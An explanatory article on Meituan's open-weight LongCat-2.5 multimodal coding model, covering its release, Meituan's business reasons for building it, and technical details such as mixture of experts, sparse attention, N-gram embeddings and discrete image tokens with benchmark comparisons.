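# LongCat-2.5: Meituan's open-weight vision and coding model

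## What did Meituan release in November 2026?

LongCat-2.5 is a large language model from Meituan, a Chinese company whose main business is meal delivery. It takes in text, images and video, and answers in text, including computer code. Meituan announced the model on 2 November 2026 and made it available to the public the same day through a chat website and an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. On 9 November, the company put the model itself on Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share their work. Anyone can now download it under the MIT License, a permissive software license that allows commercial use.

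Meituan's technical team first announced LongCat-2.5 on its official account, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团技术团队发布LongCat-2.5* (2026), a brief in a Chinese business daily. Meituan planned from the start to offer the model for download. TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) already mentioned upcoming releases on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a similar site for program code.

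### Weights, tokens and agents

A language model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model does with any input. LongCat-2.5 has 1.6 trillion of them. Anyone may download the model, but not everyone can run it, because even at one byte per weight it would fill 1.6 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer.

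OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers use those models over the internet, and the companies can change or withdraw the models. With open weights, users who have the hardware can run their own copy and train it further, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy. Chinese news reports call the November release 开源, "open source". "Open weights" is more precise because it doesn't imply that the developer has also published its training data and training code.

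LongCat-2.5 processes both text and images as tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a code that stands for part of an image, so the model receives a screenshot and the program behind it in the same form. It writes its answer one token at a time. Each token passes through only about 48 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, in a design called "mixture of experts". AI companies usually measure and charge for use by the token.

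LongCat-2.5 can take into account up to one million tokens at once, a limit known as its context window, according to 东方财富网's *LongCat-2.5开源* (2026), a finance site's copy of a Beijing Business Today report. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 750,000 English words, though images and video count toward the same limit.

LongCat-2.5 has 1.6 trillion parameters and a million-token context window. Shen (2026) reported the same figures for LongCat-2.0 in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, when Meituan released that model in June. For LongCat-2.5, Meituan focused instead on vision and on long coding tasks in which the model works as an agent.

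An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (Franzen, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose online shop has a broken checkout page. The developer gives the agent a screenshot, and the agent has to find the responsible code, propose a repair, and then open the page in a browser to check the result. The model only produces tokens, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it a terminal, an editor or a browser, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The same model can score higher or lower in a different harness.

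At the launch, Meituan published a table of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them, used to compare models. According to 秦 (2026) in the Beijing News report *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, the model scored between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several widely used tests and above Claude Opus 5 on some. Meituan compiled the comparison itself, partly from its own runs and partly from published results. Franzen points out that Anthropic had announced a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the launch. If Meituan's measurements are accurate, LongCat-2.5 is therefore close to the previous generation of leading models on these tests.

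### Why a delivery company builds models

English-language newspapers often compare Meituan to the American delivery firm DoorDash. Both deliver meals, but Meituan also handles restaurant visits, hotels, travel, medicines and groceries, and it delivers meals abroad under the name Keeta. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 104.6 billion yuan, 14.4% more than a year earlier, according to *美团2026年Q2财报* (2026), a report by the regional news site 东南网. Of that, 71.5 billion yuan came from "core local commerce", the division that includes food delivery.

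This division had just come through a bad year. In the summer of 2025, China's delivery platforms used subsidies to fight a price war. Meituan's daily orders for fast delivery peaked at 150 million, but core local commerce went from a profit of 13.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to a loss of 14.1 billion in the third. It returned to profit only in the second quarter of 2026, when it earned 5.7 billion yuan, as the business magazine site 虎嗅 recounted in *有红包才下单的人，美团想放弃你们了* (2026).

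Meituan nevertheless kept raising its research budget. It spent 7.7 billion yuan on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, up 22.5% from 6.3 billion a year earlier, and gave AI as the main cause, according to 甄 (2026), in *美团今年二季度经营利润转正，AI投入激增超10亿元*. An investor might well have asked why a delivery company wanted a trillion-parameter model.

On the earnings call of 28 August 2026, Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, said, "We will not become a token factory." He said the company's models and AI products would support its main business, improve the experience of users and merchants, and make the company run more efficiently. 金融界's *美团王兴：AI模型和产品将用于支持主业发展* (2026) reproduces his remarks in Chinese.

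A "token factory" is a company that trains strong general models and sells their output by the token. The technology commentator 罗 (2026), in *详解美团AI*, names ByteDance and Alibaba as the Chinese companies taking this approach, both of which also rent out computing power through their cloud businesses. Wang was telling shareholders that Meituan would not compete with them in that business. He also said that training and running its models entirely on Chinese technology would give Meituan a long-term cost advantage and more control over its own infrastructure. 时代财经's *美团二季度营收超千亿，王兴谈AI* (2026) reported that he said AI spending would have to be justified by its return and that Meituan would stay disciplined about where it put its capital.

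Meituan does sell tokens to outside developers, who pay to use LongCat-2.5 through the API at prices that Franzen calls relatively inexpensive. Wang ruled out only making these sales the main goal. A company that doesn't depend on its models for income probably also has less to lose by giving the weights away, though this is an inference that Wang did not state.

Besides training its own model, Meituan took part in the AI boom as an investor. At the end of June 2026, it owned 3.86% of Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models. That stake gained about 22.2 billion yuan during the second quarter, according to 张 (2026), in *美团Q2营收同比增长14.4%，调整后净利润25.2亿元大幅超预期*. Meituan's total profit for the quarter was 2.16 billion yuan.

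Meituan's products give a clearer idea of what it wants from its own models. Xiaotuan, a consumer assistant inside the Meituan app, can order a meal, call a car or book a table. Meituan counted more than 3.9 billion "exposures" of Xiaotuan's services over the May Day holiday. An exposure normally means only that something appeared on a screen, so the number is weak evidence of use. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reported in June that earlier LongCat versions powered assistants of this sort, but that Meituan had not disclosed how it would build LongCat-2.0 into its existing businesses.

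Merchants are the more unusual customers. Meituan offers them CatPaw, a platform for AI agents. 罗 gives the example of the owner of a shop selling malatang, a spicy soup made with ingredients the customer chooses. After closing, the owner spends hours answering bad reviews, going through the day's orders, checking the stock and deciding what to prepare for the next day. In 罗's example, the owner instead types one instruction into CatPaw and gets a report on all of it within minutes. This is a sympathetic commentator's illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why a company with millions of small merchants might want agents that can carry out a long, dull series of tasks.

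Meituan built a newer tool, a merchant workbench called Miaoshou (妙手, roughly "skilled hand"), on the LongCat models. 秦 lists Guming and Yihetang among the chains that already use it. Miaoshou can advise on tasks and also carry them out in a merchant's own software, within the permissions the merchant has given.

Meituan's technical write-up for LongCat-2.5 describes a similar case. Given figures from a brand that sells through several channels, the model drew up a profit-and-loss statement for each. It found that the value of paid orders had grown by 23.2% while channel profit had fallen by 1.7%, so the growth was costing the brand money. It then suggested how to divide resources between the channels, taking into account repeat purchases and the risk of unsold stock. Meituan chose the case, and a merchant cannot judge from one good analysis how often the model gets such analyses wrong. But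 the case is consistent with what Wang had told investors two months earlier.

### From LongCat-Flash to LongCat-2.5

Meituan set up its LongCat team in 2023 but came late to the market. Its first model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, appeared on 1 September 2025. It had 560 billion parameters, with between 18.6 and 31.3 billion active at a time. According to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025), it had no reasoning capabilities, meaning it did not work through problems at length before answering. Meituan published even this first model on GitHub and Hugging Face.

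Meituan then released a family of models, and its Hugging Face page lists ones for images, video, speech and mathematical proof. The team says there that it aims to make AI more useful in the physical world. LongCat-Next, from March 2026, is the most relevant to LongCat-2.5. It handles images, sound and text as the same kind of token, and LongCat-2.5 treats images in a related way.

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, which was nearly three times the size of the first model, on 30 June 2026. Most of the headlines were about the cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips used to train it. At the announcement, Meituan said only that it would open-source the model, as The Standard reported. It released the weights on 6 July, free for commercial use, as Caixin reported in *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026).

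Meituan put LongCat-2.5-Preview, an early version of its next model, on its API on 25 September. The preview could answer questions about images, summarize them and handle harder visual reasoning, according to documentation summarized in TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026). Meituan also said that the preview wrote better code and worked with Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw. These harnesses come from other developers, so a programmer who already used one could switch to Meituan's model without changing tools.

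The full launch on 2 November came a little over five weeks after the preview. In its announcement, which the technology site IT之家 closely paraphrased in *美团龙猫发布LongCat-2.5原生多模态AI模型* (2026), Meituan emphasized long tasks, namely work in complicated codebases and whole software projects from start to finish. It also promoted "visual coding", which is writing software from something seen, such as a design or a 3D scene. Office work got more attention a week later, when Meituan released the weights. *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (杨, 2026) describes a model that can read several documents together and produce a finished report or presentation.

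Sources differ by a day on the date of that last step. *美团LongCat-2.5开源*, a news flash from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, puts it on 10 November. The Beijing Business Today report says Meituan released the weights on the evening of the 9th. Franzen's article also gives the 9th, and it went online at 3:04 that afternoon in California, just after seven in the morning of the 10th in Beijing. The 9th is therefore the right date, and the news flash was probably a day late.

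The team told 杨 that it chose the license to lower the barrier to using the model and to encourage people to modify and share it.

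## How is the language model inside LongCat-2.5 built?

Meituan built LongCat-2.5 on LongCat-2.0 and kept the same size. Most of the published detail about the design comes from papers on earlier LongCat models and from the LongCat-2.0 model card, the documentation page published with the weights. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 describes Meituan's technical blog on 2.5 in *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). The article reports that 2.5 has experts and a component called N-gram embedding, but it doesn't mention LongCat Sparse Attention or multi-token prediction. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists both for the older model. LongCat-2.5 probably kept them, judging by its million-token context window, which would be hard to offer without something similar.

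The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers (6,144 of them in LongCat-Flash, the first model of the family). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 28 in LongCat-Flash. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks then transform the vector without reference to other tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Image tokens go through the same stack as text tokens.

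### One token in a mixture-of-experts layer

Feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters in a model like this, and a mixture of experts avoids running all of them. Each layer contains hundreds of small feed-forward networks, the experts, along with a router. The router multiplies the token's vector by its own weights to get a score for each expert, then rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds the results together. In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's LongCat team gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

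MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + …

Here x is the token's vector and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The weight gᵢ is the expert's score if the router chose it, and zero otherwise. An expert with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the chips don't have to run it.

Suppose a layer had four experts with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a token, and ran the top two. The output would be 0.4 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The next token might go to a different pair. The router and the experts learn during training which tokens go to which experts, without anyone assigning the experts subjects such as law or Python.

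A model does roughly two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. With 48 billion active parameters, each token takes about 96 billion operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would require 3.2 trillion, or 33 times as many. Activating only some of the experts saves computation but not memory, because the idle experts must stay loaded in case the next token uses them. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing a token with earlier ones, which depends on the length of the text.

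The experts are spread across many chips, so each layer has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results. LongCat-Flash has a shortcut in each layer that lets the chips run an ordinary feed-forward network during this traffic. The share of time lost to the traffic fell from 25.3% to 8.4%, and test models with and without the shortcut learned almost equally well.

### Why the number of active parameters varies

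The 48 billion figure is an average. LongCat-2.0 reportedly uses 33 to 56 billion parameters, depending on the token. The variation comes from a design used in LongCat-Flash, where each layer has 512 real experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts. A zero-computation expert returns the vector it receives unchanged, without doing any computation. The router always picks 12 of the 768 experts for each token. If four of the 12 are zero-computation experts, the chips run only eight real ones for that token.

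LongCat-Flash's published figures fit this. The model has between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion active parameters. If it uses no real experts at the minimum and 12 in every layer at the maximum, each real expert per layer adds about 1.06 billion parameters across the whole model. Eight real experts per layer then bring the total to 27 billion, the average the team reports. The same calculation for LongCat-2.0, 33 billion plus eight twelfths of the 23 billion between its minimum and maximum, gives 48 billion. LongCat-2.0 therefore seems to use the same two-to-one ratio of real to zero-computation experts, although its model card doesn't mention the zero-computation kind.

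The team chose this design because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In LongCat-Flash's first layer, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, numbers and punctuation marks consistently got fewer real experts. The pattern was weaker in the last layer, though in Chinese text the tokens just before a punctuation mark tended to get fewer. The team hypothesizes that early layers allocate computation by the current token's meaning, and later layers by how hard the next token is to predict.

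Without some control, the router underused the zero-computation experts. The team therefore gave each real expert a bias, a small number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but not when weighting their outputs. The target is an average of eight real experts among each token's 12 choices, so each of the 512 real experts should receive about 0.13% of all choices. Training lowers the bias of any expert that gets more than that and raises the bias of any that gets less. After about 20 billion training tokens, the average number of real experts per token had settled within 1% of the target. The number still varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation that grew to about three experts.

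To test whether this variation helps, the team compared two smaller models with the same average computation. One always used eight real experts, for 6 billion active parameters. The other varied between 4.2 and 7.0 billion and had a consistently lower error on text held back from training. This is good evidence that the variation helps, but the test models had an eighth of LongCat-2.5's active parameters.

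### LongCat Sparse Attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it and takes a weighted mix of their contents. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one 1,000 times longer needs about 500 billion, a million times as many. For an agent that has to keep a large codebase in its context, these comparisons soon take up most of the computation.

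Meituan's attention method builds on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek added a small scoring network, called the indexer, to each attention layer and trained it to imitate full attention. For each new token, the indexer scores all the earlier tokens and picks 2,048. The compute-heavy attention step runs only on those tokens, which make up 0.2% of a million-token text.

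But the indexer still has to score every earlier token. When the model is generating text, the indexer takes 26% of an attention layer's time with 4,000 tokens of context, and 90% with about a million. The chosen tokens are also scattered through memory, so the chips have to fetch them one by one and reach only about 4.5% of their peak memory speed. LongCat Sparse Attention changes the indexer in three ways to reduce these delays.

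*Streaming-aware indexing* deals with the scattered memory by reserving 1,040 of the 2,048 places for two runs of adjacent tokens, the first 16 in the text and the most recent 1,024. The indexer picks the other 1,008 from anywhere in between. Zan and colleagues found that the opening and most recent tokens already received about 83% of the attention in a LongCat model with 69 billion parameters and full attention, so reserving this many places for them is less wasteful than it may seem.

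*Cross-layer indexing* runs the indexer in every second layer and reuses its list of tokens in the next. Neighboring layers share only 57% of their selected tokens, but the tokens on one layer's list still account for 93% of the next layer's attention. The indexer has to learn from both layers for this to work. In a test that involved finding one line in a 128,000-token text, accuracy was 96% with this training and 70% without it. When four layers shared a list, accuracy was 82% even with the training, so the team limited sharing to two layers.

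*Hierarchical indexing* shortens the search. It divides the text into pages of 128 tokens, gives each page a rough score based on averages of its tokens, and keeps the best 1,024 pages. The indexer then scores individual tokens only within those pages. In a text of a million tokens, those pages make up an eighth of the text.

The table shows how much each part saves when one attention layer processes 2,048 new tokens with about a million tokens in context. The cross-layer figure is half the measured indexer time.

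| Part | What it speeds up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming-aware | Attention to the chosen tokens | 9.7 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Cross-layer | Indexer, average per layer | 192.7 ms | about 96 ms |
| Hierarchical | One run of the indexer | 192.7 ms | 46.9 ms |

At this length the indexer takes nearly all the time, so streaming-aware indexing alone makes the whole layer only 2% faster. It helps more in training and with short texts, where a layer runs up to 1.49 times as fast. Hierarchical indexing slows the indexer down at 128,000 tokens or fewer. In their speed tests, Zan and colleagues used it only at 256,000 tokens or more, and only while the model was processing its input. With all three parts, the 69-billion-parameter model processed its input up to 3.6 times as fast as with DeepSeek's method and generated its output up to 1.4 times as fast.

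To test whether skipping 99.8% of the text makes a model miss things, Zan and colleagues trained versions of two LongCat models with full attention and with their own sparse attention. On HELMET, a collection of tests on long documents, the 560-billion-parameter model scored 64.4 with sparse attention and 62.7 with full attention. Most of that lead came from one category, in which the full-attention version wrote longer answers and more often ran into the length limit, so the two versions seem about equal.

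Those scores don't show a small drop in coding performance, which matters for a coding model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software, the 69-billion-parameter model solved 68.2% of the tasks without hierarchical indexing and 65.2% with it. On a version of the test with several programming languages, it fell from 59.3% to 56.0%. Some of the drop could be chance, but it appeared on both tests. Hierarchical indexing needs no training, so whoever runs the model can leave it off, though the model will then read long inputs more slowly.

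The LongCat-2.0 model card lists all three parts and describes the same setup, in which two layers share one list. The measurements come from the smaller models, so the size of the gains may be different in 2.0 and 2.5.

Sparse attention also doesn't reduce memory use, because the model has to keep every earlier token in case it is among the 2,048 selected next. In LongCat-Flash, each token takes up 1,152 bytes in each of 56 attention layers (two for each of its 28 main layers). At a million tokens, that would be about 65 gigabytes for a single conversation, on top of the weights.

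### N-gram embedding

Before the first layer, the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table of embeddings. In an ordinary model, "bank" has one entry, whether the word before it was "river" or "investment", and the layers above have to work out the difference. N-gram embedding adds tables for short runs of tokens, so that "river bank" and "investment bank" start out with different vectors. (An n-gram is a run of n tokens.)

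LongCat-Flash has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which makes about 17 billion possible pairs, too many to give each pair its own row in a table. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a hash, a fixed formula that turns a run of tokens into a row number. With a toy vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a table of 3,001 rows, the formula for token 12 followed by token 7 computes 12 × 1,000 + 7 = 12,007, divides by 3,001 and keeps the remainder, 3. The model reads row 3 and combines it with the ordinary vector for token 7.

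Different runs sometimes land on the same row and have to share it. Liu and colleagues reduce the effect of these collisions by using several tables of different sizes, since two runs that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. They also found that collisions between pairs rise sharply when the number of rows is close to a whole multiple of the vocabulary size. In the toy example, if the table had exactly 3,000 rows, token 7 could only land on row 7, 1,007 or 2,007, whatever came before it.

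Reading one row takes the same small amount of computation however many rows there are, so the tables add parameters that take up memory but need almost no computation. Extra experts also add parameters without adding much computation, so Liu and colleagues tested which is the better use of the same memory. They trained small models, with 280 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and compared each model that had N-gram tables with one of the same total size that had more experts instead.

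Adding experts worked better than adding N-gram tables when a model had few experts. Each further expert helped less once a model already had many, and the tables then worked better as long as they held no more than about half of all parameters. LongCat-2.0's tables are far below that limit, with 135 billion parameters, or about 8% of the total. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the 68.5-billion-parameter model from which 2.0 inherited the method, the tables hold more than 30 billion.

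Meituan overstates the evidence when it writes in the LongCat-2.0 model card that following these rules will "guarantee the robust superiority" of the method over experts alone. The advantage grew as Liu and colleagues made their models wider, which is encouraging for a very large model, but it shrank as they added layers. Their largest comparison, in which LongCat-Flash-Lite beat a model of the same total size with more experts instead, was also run at only about 6% of LongCat-2.0's active parameters. 智东西 reports that LongCat-2.5's training system splits an N-gram embedding layer across chips, so the new model has such a layer, though its size may not be the same.

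### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally runs all its layers once for every token it generates. Moving weights from memory to the processors takes much of the time, so checking several tokens at once takes little longer than producing one. Multi-token prediction uses this to generate text faster. A small add-on to LongCat-2.0 predicts the next three tokens in three quick steps. The main model then checks all three in a single pass, keeps those before the first mistake, and adds one token of its own, so each pass yields between one and four tokens.

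Zan and colleagues measured an average of 3.11 tokens per pass in a model with sparse attention, against 3.15 with full attention. The average was 3.46 on a test of retrieving passages from long texts and 2.88 on competition mathematics, where the next token is presumably harder to guess. Bad guesses waste time but don't make the answer worse, because the main model rejects them. The team could therefore let all three guessing steps share one indexer list, whereas only two layers share each list in the main model.

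Writing 3.11 tokens per pass speeds the model up by less than 3.11 times, because guessing and checking also take time. Suppose that each guess took 5% as long as an ordinary pass and that checking took 1.2 times as long. Writing 3.11 tokens would then take as long as 1.35 ordinary passes, so the model would be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without guessing. LongCat-Flash had a simpler version that guessed one token ahead and was right about 90% of the time.

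### Pretraining and long texts

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. LongCat-2.0 was pretrained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to its model card, compared with about 20 trillion for LongCat-Flash. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so LongCat-2.0's pretraining needed roughly 10²⁵ operations. LongCat-2.5 presumably benefits from the same training, because Meituan built it on LongCat-2.0.

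Most pretraining uses short texts because long ones take more compute. LongCat-Flash began with sequences of 8,192 tokens and moved up to 32,000 and then 128,000 near the end. Zan and colleagues trained a small LongCat model with a million-token window in five stages, from 32,000 tokens to a million. They switched from full to sparse attention at 128,000, about the length at which sparse attention becomes faster to train. LongCat-2.0 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in million-token sequences.

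Meituan did much more long-context training for LongCat-2.5. 秦 reports that during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final tuning, the model trained on several trillion tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens. That could be around ten times as much long-context training as LongCat-2.0 received, but the two figures may not be comparable, because "up to a million" can include many shorter sequences. According to 智东西, Meituan also added more long trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent working through a task. Books and code contain few examples of someone running a command, reading the error and trying again a hundred steps later.

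## How does LongCat-2.5 take in images and video?

Text is easy to split into tokens because it already consists of symbols. An image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its color, with no such ready-made units. Developers use two main designs to get images into a language model.

In the more common design, an image encoder (a neural network trained on pictures) divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Developers call these vectors continuous because their numbers can take any value. A small adapter converts the vectors to the length that the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside its word vectors. Qwen3-VL, a family of vision models from the Chinese company Alibaba, works this way.

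LongCat-2.5 also starts with an image encoder, but then replaces each vector with the closest matches from a fixed, learned vocabulary. Only the numbers of the matching entries go on to the language model, which looks up vectors for them in its own tables, as it does for words. The obvious disadvantage is that the language model can't recover anything the matching entries leave out. The advantage is that an image becomes a sequence of whole numbers, which Meituan can store and process with much of the software it already has for text.

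### From pixels to image tokens

Meituan developed this method for an earlier model, LongCat-Next, and 智东西 reports that LongCat-2.5 uses the same kind of encoder and chooses entries the same way. The sizes below come from the LongCat team's paper *LongCat-Next* (2026). LongCat-Next has 68.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and Meituan may have changed some of the sizes for the much larger LongCat-2.5.

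LongCat-Next processes images at native resolution, which means it keeps each image's size and shape and uses more tokens for larger images. Many encoders instead resize every image to the same square, which can make the text in a wide screenshot unreadable. Each LongCat-Next image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1,400 by 840 pixels becomes 50 × 30 = 1,500 tokens. An image of 1,736 by 1,736 pixels, the largest size used to train the tokenizer, becomes 3,844 tokens.

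The team calls its encoder a "semantic-and-aligned encoder". Such an encoder has learned from captions, questions about images and text-reading exercises, together with a language model, so its vectors already reflect what people ask about pictures. The team's aim, which it calls semantic completeness, is that the tokens should be as good as the image for answering any question about it:

P(answer | tokens, question) ≈ P(answer | image, question)

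The left side is the probability of an answer given the tokens, and the right side is its probability given the original image. This is a goal that the team couldn't prove it had met, since nobody can test every question. The team used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL instead of training its own, and noted that a better encoder might improve the results.

### Residual vector quantization

The next step turns each of the encoder's vectors into whole numbers. Vector quantization does this with a codebook, a numbered list of vectors, by finding the entry nearest to the encoder's vector and keeping only that entry's number. A single codebook rarely has a very close match. Residual vector quantization therefore subtracts the match from the vector and looks up the remainder, or residual, in another codebook, and so on for a set number of levels. With r₀ as the starting vector and L levels,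 the algorithm is:

- qₗ = the entry in codebook l that is nearest to rₗ₋₁
- rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − qₗ
- approximation = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L

If the vector is (3.7, −1.2) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (4, −1), subtracting that entry leaves a remainder of (−0.3, −0.2). The entry in the second codebook nearest to this remainder is (−0.25, −0.25), and subtracting it leaves (−0.05, 0.05). The two entries add up to (3.75, −1.25). The distance between the approximation and the original falls from 0.36 after one level to 0.07 after two.

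A single codebook would need far more entries to be equally accurate. Suppose the first codebook in the example contains every pair of whole numbers from −8 to 8, which makes 17 × 17 = 289 entries. The remainders then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second codebook can cover them in steps of a quarter with only 5 × 5 = 25 entries. The two codebooks have 314 entries in total, while a single codebook with quarter steps from −8 to 8 would need 65 × 65 = 4,225. Each further level covers a smaller range, so its entries can be spaced more closely.

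LongCat-Next has eight codebooks of 16,384 entries each, or 131,072 entries in all, which is also the size of LongCat-Flash's text vocabulary. Each patch gets one entry from every codebook, so there are 16,384⁸, or about 5 × 10³³, possible combinations. An image token can therefore carry up to 112 bits of information, compared with 17 for a text token.

The entries in a real codebook are learned during training, so they don't form a neat grid. Each entry moves toward the average of the vectors for which it is the nearest match, and entries that match almost nothing are reset using the current batch of images. The team trained the codebooks on about 50 million images, then froze them along with the encoder.

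The language model receives the eight numbers for each patch but not the codebook vectors they stand for. It has one embedding table for each of the eight codebooks. It uses each number to look up a row in the matching table, then adds the eight rows together, so a patch takes up one place in the context window instead of eight. The tables start with random values and are trained along with the rest of the language model. If (4, −1) is entry 212 in its codebook, for example, the model receives only the number 212 and learns an embedding for it from scratch.

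From this point on, the model treats image tokens like text. Unlike some other multimodal models, LongCat-Next doesn't reserve experts for images or let each patch draw on the patches after it, though some of its experts came to specialize in images or sound during training.

### Do discrete tokens lose fine detail?

Critics of discrete tokens argue that a finite vocabulary must discard detail, so a model that uses one can never match the vision of a model with continuous vectors. The worry is serious because LongCat-Next reduces a patch of 28 by 28 pixels from 18,816 bits, at three bytes of color per pixel, to 112. In a screenshot of code with letters 8 pixels wide and 14 high, one patch would hold about seven characters, and confusing a colon with a semicolon could break the program.

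The LongCat team tested the objection by training discrete and continuous versions of a model on equal amounts of data. In the first stage, the language model and encoder stayed frozen while the parts connecting them learned to describe images. Later training taught the model to answer questions. To save computation, the team ran at least some of its ablations (experiments that change one part at a time) on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, OCRBench tests reading text in images and is scored out of 1,000. The other benchmarks are scored out of 100 and cover scanned documents (DocVQA), charts (ChartQA), college-level questions (MMMU) and visual mathematics (MathVista).

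| Training tokens, first stage + later | Version | OCRBench | DocVQA | ChartQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 4 billion | Continuous | 779 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 49.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.1 + 4 billion | Discrete | 598 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 5 + 4 billion | Continuous | 776 | 88.9 | 80.6 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| 5 + 4 billion | Discrete | 720 | 86.7 | 76.8 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| 5 + 300 billion | Continuous | 858 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 75.0 |
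| 5 + 300 billion | Discrete | 844 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 |

With little training, the discrete version was much worse, especially at reading text. With the most training, the two were nearly equal. The team's explanation is that the discrete version has more to learn. Continuous vectors for similar patches are similar from the start, while the random rows for entries 212 and 213 are unrelated until training gives them a meaning. This fits the results well, because more training would not have closed so much of the gap if lost detail had been the main problem. The discrete version still trailed by 14 points on OCRBench, though, which tests reading text, where lost detail would be expected to hurt.

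The team also tried the discrete version without its "pre-buffer", a small network that reprocesses the eight rows after the model adds them together. In the runs with 5 + 4 billion tokens, the pre-buffer raised OCRBench from 705 to 720 and DocVQA from 85.2 to 86.7, but lowered MMMU from 49.8 to 48.0 and MathVista from 56.7 to 54.2. The pre-buffer seems to help with reading text, but the results give mixed support to the team's broader claim that it makes the tokens more expressive.

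In a later experiment, reported in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on images from the newer Qwen encoder used in Qwen3-VL, each time with a different number of 16,384-entry codebooks. Li works at Meituan and several other authors were interns there, so the experiment is not an independent check.

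| Codebooks | Bits per patch | Average of eight tests | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 51.2 | 367 |
| 2 | 28 | 59.8 | 563 |
| 4 | 56 | 63.0 | 625 |
| 8 | 112 | 64.0 | 652 |
| 16 | 224 | 64.0 | 649 |
| None (continuous) | – | 64.6 | 676 |

A single codebook is as bad for reading as the critics say. With eight codebooks, as in LongCat-Next, the average score is within a point of the continuous version's. Using sixteen adds nothing, probably because the later codebooks have only tiny remainders left to encode. Zou and colleagues raised the average to 65.3 with sixteen codebooks that each work from the whole vector instead of a remainder. 杨 and 智东西 both describe residual quantization in LongCat-2.5, so the model probably doesn't have this improvement.

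The same experiments show that a less accurate approximation can give better results, which complicates the usual explanation of why more levels help. Zou and colleagues kept only every other level of the eight-level codes, leaving out the first and coarsest. The mean squared error was then nine times that of a single ordinary codebook, yet the model scored 60.7 instead of 51.2. This is possible because the language model never uses the approximation. It gets the numbers and learns its own vectors for them, so the codes only have to differ when the images differ in a way that matters. A small remainder, as in the worked example, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will understand an image.

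At full scale, the LongCat team compared LongCat-Next with a Qwen3-VL model that also has about 3 billion active parameters. Qwen3-VL scored higher at reading text (903 to 865 on OCRBench) and counting objects (90.6 to 82.1 on CountBench). LongCat-Next scored higher at reasoning about scientific charts (60.1 to 48.9 on CharXiv) and made fewer errors in transcribing English documents. On two tests of finding the right place to click in a screenshot, each model won one by a small margin. The two models had different training data, so these results can't isolate the effect of discrete tokens, but they do show that a discrete model can compete with a good continuous one.

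### Detail lost before and after quantization

Encoding an image loses detail even before quantization. The LongCat team attached a small decoder to several frozen encoders and trained it to reconstruct the original images from the encoders' vectors, without codebooks. The Qwen encoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.2 decibels, while an untrained encoder with random weights reached 30.5, where a higher number means a closer copy. Training an encoder to recognize what is in an image evidently makes it discard much of the image's exact appearance, so a continuous model with the same encoder would lose that detail too.

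Meituan's newer tokenizer, described in *dNaViT* (2026), is designed to restore some of this detail. It takes information from the encoder's middle layers, which keep more of the fine detail, and adds it to the final vector. It also replaces residual quantization with product quantization, which cuts the vector into pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. For (3.7, −1.2), one codebook would match 3.7 and another would match −1.2.

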